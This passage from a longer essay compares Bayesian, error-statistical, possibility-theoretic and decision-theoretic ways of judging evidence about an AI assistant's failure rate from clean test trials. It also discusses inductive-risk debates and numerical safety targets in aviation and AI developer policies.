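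A company that automatically produces thousands of variants of one assistant might meet these conditions. It could test a random sample of variants on 100,000 tasks each and use the results as the base rate for the others. A new flagship model is a harder case because it has few predecessors and its developer has deliberately changed it to fail less often. It could also be assigned to several populations, whether the developer's earlier models, all models of similar size or all customer-service assistants, and each could give a different base rate.

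Small populations also leave the base rate uncertain. If 1 of 20 audited systems is good, the observed share is 5%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.13% to 25%. Across that interval, the probability that a system with a clean result is good runs from 2% to 83%. An evaluator could report that whole range, but the single figure of 44% implied by the 5% share would be too precise.

A longer test reduces the influence of the base rate. If 5% of systems are good, the probability that a passing system is good rises from 44% with 300 clean trials to 92% with 600.

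### Severity as risky prediction

Some Bayesians want to keep severity but define it differently. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) starts from Popper's idea that a theory earns credit by making risky predictions. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, one theory predicts three rainy days in Turin next month and another predicts rain only on the 3rd, 4th and 7th. The second theory's success would be far more impressive, because it allows only one of the 4,060 ways three rainy days can fall in a 30-day month.

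Van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's measure gives no credit for this kind of risk and ignores what is normal in a given situation. In an example of Mayo's, a water plant's cooling system leaks. The discharged water should be at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. The average of 100 measurements is 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. They point out that the severity would still be 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, although an average of 152 would then obviously call for action.

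Mayo replies that the test would show an enormous excess over 100 degrees, so the normal temperature isn't ignored. A reading 52 standard errors above normal might also mean that the thermometer is broken. But the reading wouldn't be evidence for a temperature above 153, because a true average of 153 would produce a reading above 152 about 84% of the time. This seems right, since the plant's managers can have an excellent reason to act without evidence that the temperature is above 153.

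In their own account, van Dongen and colleagues locate severity in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. A severe test compares hypotheses that make specific and clearly different predictions, so it can be expected to produce a large Bayes factor one way or the other. They imagine a trial of two treatments with 20 patients each. A specific hypothesis puts the success rates at 20–30% and 70–80%, and a vague one puts them only below and above 50%. If the results fit both perfectly, the Bayes factor in favour of the specific hypothesis is about 16.5, compared with 3.9 for the vague one. (Both are relative to a model that allows any success rates.)

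They then restate Mayo's principle in Bayesian terms. In their version, there is evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor in its favour exceeds some threshold and the probability of misleading evidence for the claim would be low if its competitor were true.

### Both accounts applied to 300 clean trials

When a claim covers part of the range of a broader model, its Bayes factor against that model is the claim's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. Van Dongen and colleagues describe this as fit divided by complexity. After 300 clean trials, with a uniform prior over all failure rates, the two accounts give:

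| Claim | Prior probability | Posterior probability | Bayes factor | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ is below 50% | 0.5 | nearly 1 | 2 | nearly 1 |
| $p$ is below 1% | 0.01 | 0.951 | 95 | 0.951 |
| $p$ is below 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.260 | 260 | 0.259 |
| $p$ is exactly zero | 0 | 0 | 301 | 0 |

The Bayes factor rises as the claim gets more specific, while severity falls. On the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use, a Bayes factor above 100 is "extreme" evidence. The evaluation would therefore be extreme evidence that the assistant never fails, even though a system that fails 1 time in 1,000 would produce the same clean result 74% of the time.

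Mayo calls this kind of mistake non-exhaustive contrastivism: treating a claim as well supported because some chosen rival does much worse. One white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite factor, but it is hardly evidence that the share is 90%. The rival model in the table does cover every failure rate, but it spreads its prior so widely that it gives a clean result a very low probability.

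A Bayesian can reply that the rival hypothesis was badly chosen. If the rival to "below 0.1%" is a rate between 0.1% and 1%, with a uniform prior within each range, the Bayes factor is only about 3.4. A Bayesian can also point out that the posterior probability of 0.26 leaves the claim far from established. Both replies are fair, but they mean that a Bayes factor can't be interpreted without knowing the rival hypothesis and the priors.

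The table also partly supports van Dongen and colleagues. Severity is highest for the claim that $p$ is below 50%, which could have been established with fewer than 300 trials. A claim can have high severity without being informative, so an evaluator should report the strongest claim that reaches the chosen severity.

For two specific rates, the accounts nearly agree before the test. If the evaluator compares 0.1% with 1% and requires a Bayes factor of 10, only a clean result, with a factor of 15, is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the true rate is 1%, a clean result is misleading and has a probability of 4.9%, which is one minus the severity of "$p$ is below 1%". At the same true rate, the probability of an inconclusive result is 37%.

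The two sides disagree again about how to judge the result after the test. Van Dongen and colleagues acknowledge that, once the data are in, a Bayes factor is the same whether or not the test was severe. In the example of the ten unrelated variants, the factor for the announced one is still 15, although a search through ten systems that all fail 1% of the time has a 40% chance of producing such a factor. Mayo argues that they can't require evidence to have a low probability of misleading us and also ignore the search. If they count the search against the evidence, they give up the likelihood principle. If they don't, their second condition has no role in judging the result.

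This objection succeeds against their definition as stated, with its "if and only if". They could weaken the definition and say that error probabilities help people design tests but don't affect the evidence afterwards. That position is consistent, but Mayo would not accept it as an account of severity.

Other Bayesians doubt that error statistics has any advantage. In *Error and Inference*, a review of a book edited by Mayo and Spanos, Robert (2011) points out that severity also requires a probability model for the case in which the claim is false. He doesn't see why a Bayes factor couldn't serve the same purpose. For a failure rate, however, the binomial model provides this, and an error statistician, unlike a Bayesian, doesn't have to weight the possible rates. Robert's objection applies in full to a claim without a model, such as "the assistant is safe".

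### Bayesian models that can be refuted

In 2013, Andrew Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi proposed a middle position, which Gelman and Hennig call falsificationist Bayesianism. In this approach, an analyst uses a prior and calculates a posterior, but treats the whole model as a conjecture and tries to refute it with error-statistical tests.

Gelman and Hennig use a sequence of 20 zeroes, 20 ones and 10 more zeroes to show why Bayesians need to be able to reject a model. Suppose each 1 is a failure by an AI assistant. A strict subjective Bayesian who judged beforehand that the order of the trials didn't matter can't drop that assumption after seeing the data, and has to treat them as 20 failures in 50 trials. But if the order didn't matter, the chance that all 20 failures would be consecutive is less than 1 in a trillion. A falsificationist Bayesian would reject the model and look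 for what caused the failures to start at trial 21 and stop at trial 41.

The same kind of check can count against a prior. In the previous section, the more pessimistic prior, Beta(5, 45), gave the claim that $p$ is below 1% a probability of only 0.27 after 300 clean trials. Under that prior, the chance of a clean result was about 1 in 22,000, so the result is a strong reason to doubt the prior. The result also counts against the uniform prior, under which its chance was 1 in 301. But an evaluator who then switches to a more optimistic prior has used the same 300 trials twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it, a problem that a check on fresh trials avoids.

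These checks depend on results that could have occurred but didn't, so they violate the likelihood principle. They also share the limits of other error-statistical tests. Gelman and Hennig note that several quite different models can fit the same data and lead to different conclusions, and that error probabilities usually don't account for how the analyst arrived at the model.

### Support that doesn't have to add up

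Ryan Martin and his colleagues depart from both sides by dropping the rule that the support for a claim and for its denial must add up to 1. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, first measure how well each failure rate fits the actual result $x$, with the relative likelihood $R(x, p)$. This is the likelihood of $p$ divided by the highest likelihood that any rate gives the same result. They then calculate how often a system with that rate would produce a fit at least as bad:

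$$\pi(p) = P\big(R(X, p) \le R(x, p);\ p\big).$$

The *possibility* of a claim is the highest value of $\pi$ among the failure rates the claim allows. Its *support*, also called necessity, is one minus the possibility of the claim's denial.

After 300 clean trials, $R$ is 0.049 for a failure rate of 1%. The results that fit that rate no better than a clean run does are zero failures and nine or more failures, and at that rate their total probability is about 0.053. Higher rates are even less possible, so the support for "$p$ is below 1%" is 0.947, close to its severity of 0.951. The support for "$p$ is below 0.5%" is 0.76, compared with a severity of 0.78. No result would fit a rate of 0.1% better than a clean run does, so the support for "$p$ is below 0.1%" is zero, compared with a severity of 0.26. The opposite claim has no support either, so the evaluator can say that the data don't settle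 whether $p$ is below 0.1%.

Ordinary posteriors can't express this, and Cella and Martin argue that this limitation makes them unreliable for some claims. Suppose $p$ is exactly 1% and the claim is that $p$ lies *outside* the range from 0.999% to 1.001%. With a uniform prior and 300 trials, this false claim gets a posterior probability of at least 0.998 whatever the result. Nobody tests claims like this, but the example shows that a high posterior can come entirely from the prior.

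Cella and Martin prove that the probability of giving support of 0.95 or more to *any* false claim about $p$ is at most 5%, even if the evaluator picks the claims after seeing the data. Severity has the same property for claims that $p$ is below some value. If the evaluator may also choose between "below" and "above" after seeing the result, the limit for severity is 10%.

The guarantee covers choosing among claims about one system, but not choosing among systems. If all ten variants fail 1% of the time, the developer still has a 40% chance of finding one whose clean result gives the false claim a support of 0.947. Using the method also requires knowing the stopping rule, since $\pi$ depends on which results were possible.

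### What an evaluator would do differently

The dispute makes little difference to a single planned evaluation of one system. A Bayesian and an error statistician would both draw the tasks at random, check the scorer and record every version tested. The error statistician would also want to know about any other variants, and so would the Bayesian, unless confident that their failure rates were unrelated. Only the error statistician always needs the stopping rule, but writing it down takes almost no effort and lets a reader do either calculation.

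The larger difference is over prior information. If there is a well-measured base rate and the system is a random draw from the population, both sides should use it. Without such a base rate, a Bayesian has to choose a prior and defend it, while an error statistician reports a severity and leaves open how probable the claim is. More trials bring their conclusions closer together. If the evaluator believes that 5% of systems like this one fail 0.1% of the time and the rest fail 1% of the time, it takes 651 trials without a failure to make it 95% probable that the system is one of the 5%, compared with 299 for a severity of 0.95.

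An evaluator can also use a Bayesian rule and check its error probabilities. Mayo notes that regulators do this for some Bayesian clinical trials, by simulating how often an ineffective treatment would be approved. Suppose an evaluator starts with a uniform prior, runs at most 772 trials, and passes the system as soon as the posterior probability that $p$ is below 1% reaches 0.95. This rule is almost the same as the four checks described earlier, and under it too, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass about 11% of evaluations. If that is too often, the evaluator can raise the 0.95 threshold before the first trial.

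## From evidence to a decision to release

Whether an 11% chance of passing a bad system is too high depends on what happens after the system passes, which a count of failures doesn't measure. To decide, a developer also needs a list of possible actions, such as releasing the system, withholding it or testing it further; an estimate of what each action would gain or lose at each possible failure rate; and a rule for choosing an action for each possible evaluation result.

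### Tests as rules of behaviour

Neyman thought that the sole purpose of a test was to choose an action. In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, Neyman (1957) divides the last phase of research into three parts. Scientists think of possible hypotheses, deduce what each implies about the data, and then choose an action. He counts only the deduction as reasoning and calls the choice "an act of will", so he prefers the term "inductive behavior" to "inductive reasoning".

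What to do depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on what we believe. When Neyman flew on holiday, he was firmly convinced that the plane wouldn't crash, but he still bought insurance because of how bad a crash would be. For the same reason, he criticised Ronald Fisher for automatically rejecting any hypothesis with a p-value below 0.01. If a limit of 0.01 gives a test less than an even chance of detecting an important error, and a limit of 0.05 raises it to 0.8, the looser limit may be better, depending on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

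Neyman judged a rule by how often it would lead to each action in each possible situation. For a vaccine, he would ask how often the rule would lead to mass vaccination if the vaccine were toxic, and how often it would lead to abandoning a vaccine that protects 95% of children. Mathematicians can calculate these frequencies, but what counts as success is a subjective matter outside mathematics, as he wrote in *Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics* (1977).

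### Loss and risk

Abraham Wald, who also devised the sequential test, developed this idea into a general theory. A *loss function* $L(a, p)$ gives the loss from taking action $a$ when the failure rate is $p$. If a rule $\delta$ picks the action $\delta(x)$ after $x$ failures, its *risk* is its expected loss at a given failure rate:

$$R(p, \delta) = \sum_x L(\delta(x), p)\, P(X = x;\ p).$$

One rule often has a lower risk than another at some failure rates and a higher risk at others, so the developer needs a way to choose between them. A *Bayes rule* has the lowest average risk, with the possible failure rates weighted by a prior. A *minimax rule* has the lowest maximum risk. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any other rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher at any value of the unknown quantity.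 This is a reason to consider only Bayes rules, but the developer still has to choose a prior.

### A clean result with a severity of 0.78

Suppose that releasing the assistant that answers questions about orders would bring a benefit of 500,000 dollars, that customers will use it a million times, and that each failure costs 100 dollars. The net gain from release is

$$500{,}000 - 100 \times 1{,}000{,}000\,p,$$

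so release pays if $p$ is below 0.5%. Withholding the assistant gains and loses nothing.

The evaluator finds no failures in 300 tasks. With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate is 1/302, or about 0.33%. The developer can expect about 3,300 failures and a net gain of about 169,000 dollars, so the Bayes rule is to release. Yet the claim that $p$ is below 0.5% has passed with a severity of only 0.78. An evaluator who requires 0.95 would need 598 tasks without a failure to accept the claim.

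The two calculations are consistent because release can be profitable on average even without good evidence that $p$ is below 0.5%. With this prior, there is a 78% chance that $p$ is below 0.5%, in which case release gains 310,000 on average, and a 22% chance that $p$ is higher, in which case release loses 329,000 on average. Since the average gain and loss are about the same size, a probability well short of 95% is enough to justify release.

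The decision also depends on the prior. The pessimistic Beta(2, 18) prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.63% after the same result, so a developer who uses this prior should withhold the assistant. Both developers can agree that the severity is 0.78, but neither can decide whether to release the assistant from that number alone.

A minimax rule needs no prior, but it can lead to strange decisions. If losses are amounts of money, the minimax rule is never to release the assistant, however many tasks it completes without a failure. Never releasing keeps the maximum loss at zero, while any rule that sometimes leads to release has some chance of releasing an assistant with a failure rate above 0.5%, and so has a positive expected loss at that rate. In the preface to *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the Bayesian Leonard Savage lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentists.

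The advice is more reasonable if the developer counts a missed benefit as a loss. *Regret* is the difference between what an action brings and what the best action would have brought at the true failure rate. The table gives the highest expected loss and regret, over all possible failure rates, of four rules for 300 trials:

| Rule | Highest expected loss of money | Highest expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
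| Never release | 0 | 500,000 |
| Release after 0 failures | 27,000 | 136,000 |
| Release after at most 1 failure | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Release after at most 2 failures | 215,000 | 215,000 |

Of these rules, releasing after at most one failure has the lowest maximum regret. It is more lenient than the Bayes rule with a uniform prior, under which the developer withholds the assistant after one failure because the expected failure rate is then 0.66%. Wald also studied rules that involve chance. If the developer always releases after zero failures and about 65% of the time after one, the maximum regret falls to about 74,000.

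Minimax rules can be extremely cautious or fairly bold, depending on how the developer defines a loss. According to the mathematics history site MacTutor, Wald's theory connects these rules to games between two opponents. Preparing for the worst case makes sense against an opponent who wants the developer to lose, but nobody picks the assistant's failure rate to hurt the developer.

### What further trials are worth

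The developer can also postpone the decision and run more trials. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) includes the cost of experimentation in the decision problem, along with the losses from a wrong final decision.

More trials have value only if they could change what the developer does. Without them, the developer in the example would release the assistant. Knowing $p$ exactly would prevent a bad release, which has a 22% chance of happening and would lose 329,000 on average. That knowledge is therefore worth about 73,000, and no evaluation can be worth more.

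To value a particular number of trials, the developer calculates how probable each possible result is, using the posterior from the first 300 trials. For each result, the developer then works out the new expected failure rate and whether to release. With 300 further trials, the results that lead to release are:

| Failures in 300 further trials | Probability | New expected failure rate | Expected gain from release |
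| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.501 | 0.17% | 334,000 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.33% | 168,000 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.498% | 1,700 |

If there are three or more failures, the developer withholds the assistant and gains nothing. Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the results gives about 209,000. This is about 41,000 more than the 169,000 expected from releasing now, so 300 further trials are worth running if they cost less than about 135 each.

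The value of an extra trial falls as the number of trials grows:

| Further trials | Value | Value minus cost, at 50 per trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 300 | 41,000 | 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 68,000 | −82,000 |

If each trial costs 50, including the reviewers' time, running 300 trials is the best of these four choices. The cost should also include whatever the developer loses by releasing later. Running the 298 trials needed to reach a severity of 0.95 is sensible here only because of these costs. At 200 per trial, the developer would do better to release the assistant now than to run them.

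A single extra trial can be useless for deciding whether to release an AI assistant, because neither result would change the decision. If the assistant completed 1,000 trials without a failure and then failed the next one, the expected failure rate would rise to only 0.2%, and the developer would still release it.

### Choosing the error probabilities

The same reasoning can set the error probabilities of a test. Kaur derives a rule for choosing between an unacceptable and an acceptable failure rate. Let $C$ be the cost of releasing an unacceptable system divided by the cost of needlessly withholding an acceptable one, and let $O$ be the odds, before the test, that the system is unacceptable. The developer should release the system if

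$$\frac{P(\text{result if unacceptable})}{P(\text{result if acceptable})} \le \frac{1}{C \times O}.$$

Suppose the assistant fails either 1% or 0.1% of the time, with equal probability. Releasing it loses 500,000 if the rate is 1%, and withholding it forgoes 400,000 if the rate is 0.1%. $C$ is then 1.25, so the likelihood ratio has to be at most 0.8 to justify release. The ratio is 0.07 after no failures in 300 trials, 0.67 after one and 6.7 after two, so the developer should release the assistant if it fails at most once.

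This rule has a 20% chance of releasing an assistant that fails 1% of the time and a 4% chance of withholding one that fails 0.1% of the time. Requiring zero failures in the test would cut the first probability to the customary 5% but raise the second to 26%, making the rule worse given the losses from each error.

If a bad release is much worse than a delay, with $C$ at 100, a clean result needs a likelihood ratio of at most 0.01, which takes 509 trials. An assistant that fails 1% of the time then has a 0.6% chance of passing. Kaur also uses a ratio of 100, but compares each unacceptable rate with a rate half as high. Starting from even odds, this takes 915 clean trials for an unacceptable rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

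A developer who can't estimate the odds still has to choose a null hypothesis. The usual advice is to choose it so that the worse mistake is the type I error, because the test limits that error's probability directly. If releasing a bad assistant is the worse mistake, the null hypothesis should be that $p$ is at least 0.5%.

This choice can determine whether the developer releases the assistant. At a 5% significance level, even 300 trials without a failure would not reject that null hypothesis, so the developer withholds the assistant. If the null hypothesis is instead that $p$ is at most 0.5%, rejecting it takes at least five failures in 300 trials. A developer who releases the assistant unless the test rejects this hypothesis therefore tolerates up to four failures. An assistant that fails 1% of the time would pass about 82% of such evaluations. The developer might still prefer this rule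 if failures did little harm and delay did a great deal, but passing would be no evidence that $p$ is below 0.5%.

### Assessing the evidence before the losses

Mayo and Spanos want to assess evidence separately from these costs. They use severity to judge what a result shows, and leave others to decide how to act on it. Mayo also finds Neyman's applied work to be more about evidence than his talk of behaviour suggests, because the "act" can simply be declaring evidence against a hypothesis.

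*Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (Spanos, 2012) goes further and argues that Wald's theory distorts what frequentists aim to do. A scientist, a drug company and a government may have different losses from acting on the same drug study, but the evidence about the drug is the same for all of them. Losses come from information outside the data, so in Spanos's view they have no place in judging what the data show.

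He also thinks that a convenient loss function can make almost any method look optimal. In his example, a manufacturer of nuts and bolts knows that the buyer inspects only the first and last boxes of an order. The manufacturer could choose a loss function that makes the average of those two boxes the best estimate, even though that average leaves out every box in between.

Absurd rules can meet even Wald's minimal standard, *admissibility*. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well at every possible true value and better at some. Always reporting a failure rate of 0.4%, without looking at the data, is admissible when the loss is the squared error, because no other rule does as well if the true rate is exactly 0.4%. Spanos concludes that admissibility is little indication of whether a rule can find the truth.

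His deeper objection is less convincing. He argues that decision theorists evaluate a rule at every possible value of the unknown quantity, while frequentists want to learn its one true value. But the guarantee behind an exact upper confidence bound also has to hold at every possible failure rate, because nobody knows the true one.

Spanos accepts decision theory for *acceptance sampling*, in which a factory inspects some of its products to decide whether to ship them. Releasing the assistant is a very similar decision, because the possible actions are known and the developer can estimate their costs. His objection therefore applies to reporting the decision as evidence that the failure rate is below 0.5%, not to the calculation that favoured release.

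Suppose a bank considers the same assistant for similar requests, with the same benefit and number of uses, but each failure would cost it 1,000. The bank needs a failure rate below 0.05%, and the claim that the rate is that low has a severity of only 0.14 after 300 trials without a failure. The bank can use the first developer's count of failures and the severities calculated from it, but it can't rely on that developer's decision to release.

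*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) objects that severity still depends on someone's view of which differences matter, even though its defenders reject decision theory. This objection holds for any single severity figure. In the example, the evaluator tested the 0.5% claim because of the costs. An evaluator can largely avoid the problem by reporting severity for a range of failure rates, so that readers with other costs can find the figure they need.

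### Does accepting a claim require a value judgement?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the consequences of mistakes can't be kept out of science in this way. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Philosophers now call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

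Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions in which mistakes have different consequences, so no single standard for accepting it could suit them all. The shop and the bank illustrate his point, although an error statistician would give them severities instead of probabilities.

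Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that anyone who reports the probability of a hypothesis accepts another hypothesis, that this is its probability. An evaluator who reports a severity of 0.78 has likewise accepted that the tasks were a random sample and that the reviewers marked them correctly. The evaluator can state these assumptions and how well they have been checked, but must eventually rely on something without further argument. Rudner seems right about this, though readers for whom errors would have different consequences can still use the same report if they accept its assumptions.

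Isaac Levi gave a different answer in 1960. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that accepting one means acting on it for some practical purpose. A scientist seeking the truth can weigh the risk of error against the value of an informative answer, without considering money or harm. The scientist must still judge how cautious to be, but that judgement concerns the aims of inquiry. Levi's answer is better suited to a researcher studying how language models fail than to an evaluator whose report will decide whether a company releases one.

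Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument and extended it to earlier stages of research, pointing out that scientists also risk error when they choose methods and classify ambiguous observations. In her later work *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she notes that even philosophers who wanted scientific claims to be justified only by reason and evidence couldn't completely exclude values from that justification.

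Suppose one of the assistant's 300 answers is ambiguous. If a reviewer passes it, the expected failure rate is 0.33%, which favours release, but if the reviewer marks it as a failure, the expected rate is 0.66%, which favours withholding the assistant. A reviewer's values, such as how serious they think it is to mislead a customer, can give them a reason to be strict. The evaluator can report both counts, but can't do this for every small choice in an evaluation.

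In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. An evaluator who reports to a company's board is in a similar position, and has to decide which uncertainties to include in a short summary. Rudner advised scientists to make such judgements openly, since those who ignore them will make them haphazardly.

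### Numerical targets in aviation and AI

Aviation regulators have made some of these judgements openly by tying the permitted frequency of a failure to its consequences. Guidance for large aircraft in Europe and the United States uses these limits:

| Consequences of the failure condition | Highest permitted frequency |
| --- | --- |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
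| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours |

Regulators derived the limit for catastrophic failures from accident records. They started with about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems. They then divided the resulting rate of 1 in 10 million per flight hour among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could destroy an aircraft, which left 1 in a billion for each.

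Nobody can verify such a low rate by flying. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components and from how many of them would have to fail together. For software errors, the guidance requires more rigorous development and checking when the consequences are worse, rather than relying on a failure rate. An AI developer who copied only the figure of 1 in a billion would therefore leave out most of what makes it useful.

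Some of the best-known thresholds in AI developers' policies describe what a model can do, and don't limit how often it or its safeguards may fail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar threshold that year. Crossing one of these thresholds calls for stronger safeguards. The 0% failure rate that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is a test result, whereas a release target would need to state the highest acceptable rate and the strength of evidence required.

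Outsiders could check a numerical target only if developers published the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with both exact counts.

Even exact counts can leave the failure rate unclear. The model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, reports that it gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. A developer with a release limit of 0.5% per response couldn't tell from these figures whether the model had met it.
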